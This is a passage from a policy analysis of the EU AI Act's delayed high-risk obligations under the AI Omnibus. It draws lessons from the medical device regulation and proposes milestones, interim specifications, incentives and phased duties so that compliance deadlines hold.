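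- **Work.** In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against riders. Its ranking system marked them down for missing booked shifts without considering whether they were ill or on strike.
- **Public benefits.** The Dutch tax authority introduced a model in 2013 to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and the model treated applicants without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in December 2021. By then officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government had resigned.

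These systems were older and often simpler than today's, and the AI Act might not count all of them as AI. The Dutch model was also only part of the problem, because officials demanded full repayment over small mistakes. Still, existing law worked in all three cases, though only after people had been harmed, and in the Dutch case it took eight years.

The high-risk rules are meant to make providers find such faults before they sell a system. Amazon showed that this is possible. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. No law required Amazon to look for the bias, and a small vendor with one product and impatient investors might not look for it without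 a legal requirement.

#### What is missing until the new dates

Until December 2027, the provider of a hiring or credit system has no duty under the AI Act to manage its risks, check its training data, design it for human oversight or keep technical documentation. The delay also weakens the laws that still apply. The AI Omnibus confirms that equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents created under the AI Act, but there may be none to request until providers have to create them.

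The act's right to an explanation has a similar problem. It covers decisions based on stand-alone high-risk systems, and the Omnibus left its start date at August 2026. But the rules that define those systems start only in December 2027, so people may not be able to use the right before then.

One part of the Omnibus could help in the meantime. It already lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. The strict conditions include that providers cannot do this with other data, including artificial data, and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Careful providers can therefore test their products now, but testing is optional for the time being, so careless providers can wait.

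No one can say how many people the delay will harm without knowing how many decisions these systems make, how often those decisions are wrong or unfair, and how many of the errors the new rules would have prevented. Years of incident reports were not enough to answer this question for medical devices, and hiring and credit systems have no comparable records.

### Who benefits in the market?

Banks have been among the most visible supporters of the delay. They use AI to assess borrowers, which counts as high-risk when the borrower is an individual. The trade association Leaseurope points out that systems for detecting financial fraud are not in the high-risk category. AFME, which represents banks in Europe's financial markets, called the original timeline "extremely ambitious" and supported a delay for stand-alone systems, though it had concerns about the Commission's proposed design. When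 Parliament approved the delay in June 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks welcomed it.

Banks may still be preparing for the new rules. AFME said that its industry was already working hard on them. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advised companies to use the delay to finish their compliance work and not to treat it as a real relaxation of their duties. DataIQ's *EU AI Act Delays Offer Financial Services More Time, Not Less Responsibility* described the delay as a chance for banks and insurers to fit the new rules into their existing risk controls. Because supervisors check banks closely, banks have reasons to document their models that an ordinary employer lacks. Law firms and trade publications profit from clients who keep preparing, and their advice does not show what companies do.

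It is less clear whether the delay helps small companies. The best argument that it does is that finished standards make compliance cheaper. Before the standards exist, a start-up must pay lawyers to interpret broad requirements, while a large competitor can use its own legal department. Once the standards are available, both can follow the same text. The German AI association KIBV (2026) welcomed the Commission's plan to make the start of the rules depend on certain conditions. Legislators then dropped that plan, so small companies got more time but no guarantee that the standards would be ready by the end of it.

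Other parts of the Omnibus reduce the cost of compliance. The simplified documentation and lower caps on fines that small companies already had now extend to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business but employ fewer than 750 people and stay below certain financial limits. This relief continues after 2027, whereas the benefit of the delay ends when the rules start. Raposo, writing on Verfassungsblog, nevertheless called the changes as a whole "more cosmetic than real".

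The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. A vendor that hired compliance staff in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 has spent money that its slower competitors could keep for another 16 months. Its preparation may still help it win contracts from customers who ask for good documentation. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, expects AI governance to matter more when banks and payment companies choose their suppliers.

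Those customers will mostly be large. A bank can send a supplier a long questionnaire and have its own specialists test the product. A family-run hotel that buys a program to sort job applications can do neither, and until December 2027 it cannot look for a CE mark under the AI Act. The mark would offer only modest reassurance, because most providers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance, but it would show that someone had taken legal responsibility for specific claims. Without it, careful vendors find it harder to justify a higher price to small buyers and can be undercut by careless competitors.

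The delay affects new companies differently from the MDR, under which new devices needed a full review from 2021 while old ones stayed on sale. Until December 2027, a start-up with a new hiring tool is as free as an established vendor to sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements. After that, new companies are at a greater disadvantage than under the MDR, because the older products' advantage has no fixed end. A new company in 2030 will have to meet every high-risk requirement before its first sale, and it may be competing with a tool from 2027 that never had to meet any of them.

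## How could deadlines for AI safety obligations be set so that they hold?

The European Commission ended its 2025 evaluation of the device laws with a list of lessons that could shorten future delays, but none of them covers when a new duty should start or what to do if preparations run late. The Commission wants countries to designate and supervise notified bodies more uniformly, with stronger central management, and national authorities to find a quicker way to decide than by consensus. It also wants manufacturers to be able to talk to notified bodies earlier and know how long certification will take, and innovative and niche devices to have more flexible routes to the market.

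The consultancy EY studied the governance of the medical device laws for the Commission in 2023 and 2024. According to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment*, 17% of device companies had stopped producing devices entirely because of certification costs and administrative burden. A later deadline cannot solve this problem, because these companies needed a cheaper procedure more than extra time. EY also found that 71% of consultants and notified bodies thought trust in the system had grown, compared with 46% of companies and trade associations. This matters for deadlines because companies that doubt the system will be ready have less reason to prepare for it.

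### Counting backwards from the start date

One way to test a deadline is to count back from it through everything that has to happen first. Suppose legislators want outside assessors to approve AI systems that rank emergency calls, from 1 January 2035. (Under the AI Act, providers assess these systems themselves.)

The slow version of the calendar uses the MDR's average designation time, 1,041 days, and the upper end of the usual range for certifying a quality system and a product, 24 months. The fast version uses the time the latest designation took, 745 days, and the lower end of the certification range, 13 months. Both allow two months for providers to sign with an assessor and a year for countries to set up the authorities that designate assessors.

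| Step | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| The duty starts | 1 January 2035 | 1 January 2035 |
| Providers have signed with an assessor | 1 January 2033 | 1 December 2033 |
| Authorities have designated enough assessors | 1 November 2032 | 1 October 2033 |
| Assessors apply for designation | 26 December 2029 | 17 September 2031 |
| The law enters into force | 26 December 2028 | 17 September 2030 |
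| Total time | 6 years | 4 years and 3½ months |

Even after the AI Omnibus, the AI Act allows less time than the fast version. Its deadlines fall three years and four months after entry into force for stand-alone systems, including the biometric ones that may need an assessor, and four years after for product-embedded systems.

Standards can take even longer. The Commission cited the first AI standard 41 months after requesting it. If a provider then needs a year to prepare its file and 13 months for the assessment, the total is five and a half years, or almost six and a half if the assessment takes 24 months. The Commission would have to request standards for a duty that starts in 2035 before the law was in force.

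The calendar also depends on how many assessors count as enough. If assessors increased their output as slowly as they did under the MDR, from 34 certificates each in the first year to 76 in the third, one new assessor would need more than four and a half years to certify 300 emergency-call systems, while five would need about 17 months. A useful milestone therefore specifies how many assessors must be ready, and for which kinds of system.

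One objection is that six years is far too long for AI. ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026. Legislators who follow a six-year timeline may end up regulating products that are no longer sold.

To save time, BSI (2026), a large notified body, wants authorities to treat designation under the AI Act as an extension of an existing designation and to check only what is new, such as a body's ability to test training data. Team-NB also asks for the use of existing designations in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025). If the check took one year, the fast calendar would shrink to three years and three months.

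This would benefit established notified bodies, because new competitors would still face the full procedure. But the case for it is stronger than in 2017, when legislators distrusted the existing notified bodies, because authorities have since re-examined all of them under the MDR. The joint application in the AI Omnibus could also save time, but BSI points out that the MDR's rules on applications cover only work under the MDR. Legislators could correct this when they revise the device laws.

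### Milestones with consequences

A schedule helps only if somebody acts when a step is late. When member states, the Commission and the standards bodies missed their deadlines under the AI Act, they faced no consequences and companies got more time.

Legislators could attach a consequence to missing each milestone. For example, if a country has no working authority by the set date, organisations there could apply for designation in another country. The Commission could also publish a list of the countries and standards that are behind schedule every six months.

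Some groups would go further and put one organisation in charge. AESGP's *Joint discussion paper on Future governance of medical technologies* (2025), from the device industry, proposes a central body that could take decisions for the whole system and manage the network of notified bodies. BioMed Alliance's *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025), from medical societies, also argues that there is too little central capacity. A central body would make it clear who was responsible for a delay, but it would not necessarily be faster. The EUDAMED database was a central task from the start and still came years late.

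### A fixed date or a test of readiness

Legislators could also let the start date depend on whether the preparations are complete. The Commission proposed this for the AI Act, with a latest possible date as a safeguard, and the German AI association KIBV and some other business groups supported it.

BSI opposed making obligations wait for standards. It argued that standards are voluntary and nobody knows when they will be finished, so waiting for them leaves everyone uncertain and discourages notified bodies from investing in AI expertise. BSI preferred fixed dates, with any postponement strictly limited. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EU's data protection authorities also doubted whether a moveable deadline was compatible with legal certainty.

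A longer notice period would make planning easier but would prevent the rules from starting early. If companies had been promised 18 months' notice, the Commission could have started the rules for stand-alone systems before December 2027 only by declaring the system ready by June 2026, when the AI Omnibus was not yet in force.

Readiness is also hard to define. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that waiting for standards helps providers of AI agents "in form but not in substance", because they will still face risks the standards do not cover. And the Commission would be judging its own preparations.

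A better option may be a fixed date with an early checkpoint. Eighteen months before the obligations were due to apply, the Commission would have to report which standards, guidelines or assessors were missing, and legislators could postpone only the duties that depended on them. The cybersecurity rules for radio equipment come closest to this model. The Commission postponed their start date about a year in advance, for one specific reason, and the new date held.

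An early decision would also avoid a rushed vote. The European AI Forum, which supported more time for companies, warned that only about seven months remained to negotiate the whole AI Omnibus. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry group, wanted to settle the dates first to remove the "artificial time pressure" on the debate about the rest of the law (*AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification*, 2026).

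The drawback of a checkpoint is that companies would know exactly when to lobby for a delay. Legislators could limit this by granting a delay only if there is evidence that a standard or assessor is missing, not merely because companies are unprepared.

### Interim rules when standards are late

Late standards need not delay an obligation if companies have something else to follow. The AI Act lets the European Commission adopt common specifications for this purpose, and in May 2025 the Commission proposed changing the rules on common specifications in several other product laws.

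The need may arise again soon. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that the draft standards on bias and on data quality would probably enter public consultation in September 2026. If they then take as long as the first AI standard did, companies will get them around September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply.

Assessors need finished standards as much as companies do. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that certification bodies have no objective criteria without them. The same problem could affect the Cyber Resilience Act. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu warns that each delay in drafting standards leaves manufacturers less time to test their products before December 2027. It also warns that some manufacturers cannot assess their own products unless they follow a standard or an equivalent.

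Legislators could therefore require the Commission to publish a common specification for every requirement that still lacks a standard a year before the start date. The strongest objection is that the Commission would need many of the same experts who are already struggling to finish the standards. Companies might also have to adapt twice, first to the specification and then to the standard. A short specification would reduce both problems. For hiring tools, it might only require the provider to measure and record how often the tool wrongly rejects applicants of each sex and age group.

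### Extra time for companies that have started

When a delay is unavoidable, legislators can limit it to companies that have made an effort to comply. The conditions of the 2023 medical device extension prompted a rush of applications, but many manufacturers then seem to have stopped working on their files. A stricter extension would also require companies to submit a complete file by a later date and answer the assessor's questions within a set time.

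Team-NB wants clear rules that let notified bodies charge for the extra work caused by incomplete documents, repeated tests and manufacturers' delays. It blames frequent changes and extensions for leaving some companies much less prepared than others. Its members would collect the fees, but the proposal would also make companies pay for the delays they cause.

Such conditions can be unfair to a small company that cannot find an assessor. An exception for companies that can show assessors have turned them down several times would help. Most providers of stand-alone AI systems have no assessor to apply to, so they would need a different condition, such as registering the system and submitting a first version of its technical documentation. The AI Omnibus set no such condition. Some providers would submit worthless documents, so authorities would have to check a sample.

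Rewards can encourage companies that are able to comply early. Suppose a company saves S by waiting if the deadline moves, loses L if it does not, and gives up a reward R by waiting in either case. If p is the probability of an extension, waiting pays only if

p > (L + R) ÷ (S + L).

For a hypothetical manufacturer with S = €200,000 and L = €600,000, a reward of €100,000 raises the threshold from 75% to 87.5%. With a reward of €200,000, waiting never pays, however likely the extension is.

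Legislators could reward early compliance with a lower fee, an advantage in public purchasing, or a five-year certificate that starts on the deadline instead of the day of issue. The last option would have spared some companies that complied early with the MDR a renewal. Fewer checks for manufacturers with a good record, which TÜV-Verband suggests, could weaken safety. All these rewards help large companies most, because they can best afford to comply early, so legislators might reserve lower fees for small ones.

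### Which duties should start first?

Legislators gave the most dangerous medical devices the earliest deadline. This seems sensible, but the riskiest products often need the scarcest expertise to assess. Few notified bodies can assess active implants such as pacemakers, yet manufacturers of these implants have a year less than makers of simpler devices. The AI Act's deadlines do not follow risk in this way. A hiring tool must comply eight months before software that detects tumours, because software in medical devices goes through a different procedure.

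Legislators could instead set the deadline for each duty according to what companies need to comply with it. An employer can tell workers that it uses an AI system, and name a person to oversee it, without a standard or an assessor. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), made a similar argument when they asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

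Registration and incident reporting could usefully start before other obligations. Makers of legacy devices had to report incidents under the MDR years before they needed a new certificate, and the Cyber Resilience Act also starts its reporting duties before its main ones. If AI providers had to register and report early, authorities would know which systems were on the market and how often they failed before the full rules applied, a baseline they never had for medical devices.

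Legislators would also have to make the definition of a high-risk system apply earlier than December 2027, its current start date. The EDPB and EDPS warned that without registration, providers could wrongly claim that their systems are not high-risk and avoid public scrutiny.

However, early reporting requires a working database, which took years for medical devices, and staff who read the reports. It also works better for visible failures, such as a hospital scanner that stops working, than for discrimination, because a rejected applicant rarely learns that a hiring tool treated other people differently.

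### An end date for existing systems

The AI Act's exemption for existing systems has no end date for systems that private customers use. Reed Smith notes that the data protection authorities objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021. Legislators have since set an end date for systems that public authorities use, and they could also set one for privately used systems.

A single deadline for all AI systems could cause a rush like the one among device manufacturers in spring 2024. Legislators could avoid this by giving each system five years from its first sale. A hiring tool first sold in June 2026 would have to comply by June 2031, and one first sold in November 2027 by November 2032.

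If the exemption for older AI systems had an end date, vendors would object that they had relied on it, and some would withdraw old tools instead of documenting them. Withdrawals are a modest risk for hiring and credit systems, since most providers assess themselves and customers can usually switch to another product. The risk is greater for AI in medical devices, because an end date would add to the notified bodies' work and might remove a device that patients need. The notified body could instead check the AI when it next reviews the device.

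### Developers of the most capable models

Only a few companies develop the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them directly, without notified bodies, which removes the longest step in the timetable. The duties for these models applied on schedule, with a code of practice in place of standards, although *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) calls the AI Act's phased application "a moving target". Models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The on-time start shows that a deadline can hold without finished standards, but not that the companies comply fully.

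The AI Office could still become a bottleneck. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to give the office "adequate" resources and enough permanent experts, but set no number or date. They also gave the office more systems to supervise, and made the Commission responsible for assessing those systems before sale if outside assessment is required. BSI wants notified bodies to have a regular role in these assessments. That could reduce the office's workload, but the deadlines would again depend on the designation of notified bodies.

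Certifying every model, as with medical devices, would be too slow. If a developer released a new model every three months and each assessment took 13 months, four newer models would be out before the first was certified. It makes more sense for a regulator to examine how the developer tests and secures its models, and to keep checking as new ones are released.

The problem of companies waiting for an extension carries over to AI. A regulator can follow the preparations of five developers much more closely than those of thousands of device manufacturers, but each developer has more influence over the deadline because thousands of businesses may depend on its model. A threat to ban the model may not be credible, because a ban would hurt all of those businesses. Regulators hesitated to remove medical devices that hospitals could not replace for a similar reason. Smaller penalties are easier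 to use. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now impose periodic payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

Missing standards are a problem for AI developers too. A rule against releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability requires a test for that ability, and the test may be out of date by the time everyone agrees on it. Protecting a model from theft, reporting serious incidents and publishing a safety plan do not depend on such a test. Legislators can set an early deadline for these duties and a later one for limits on abilities, to allow time to develop and revise the tests.
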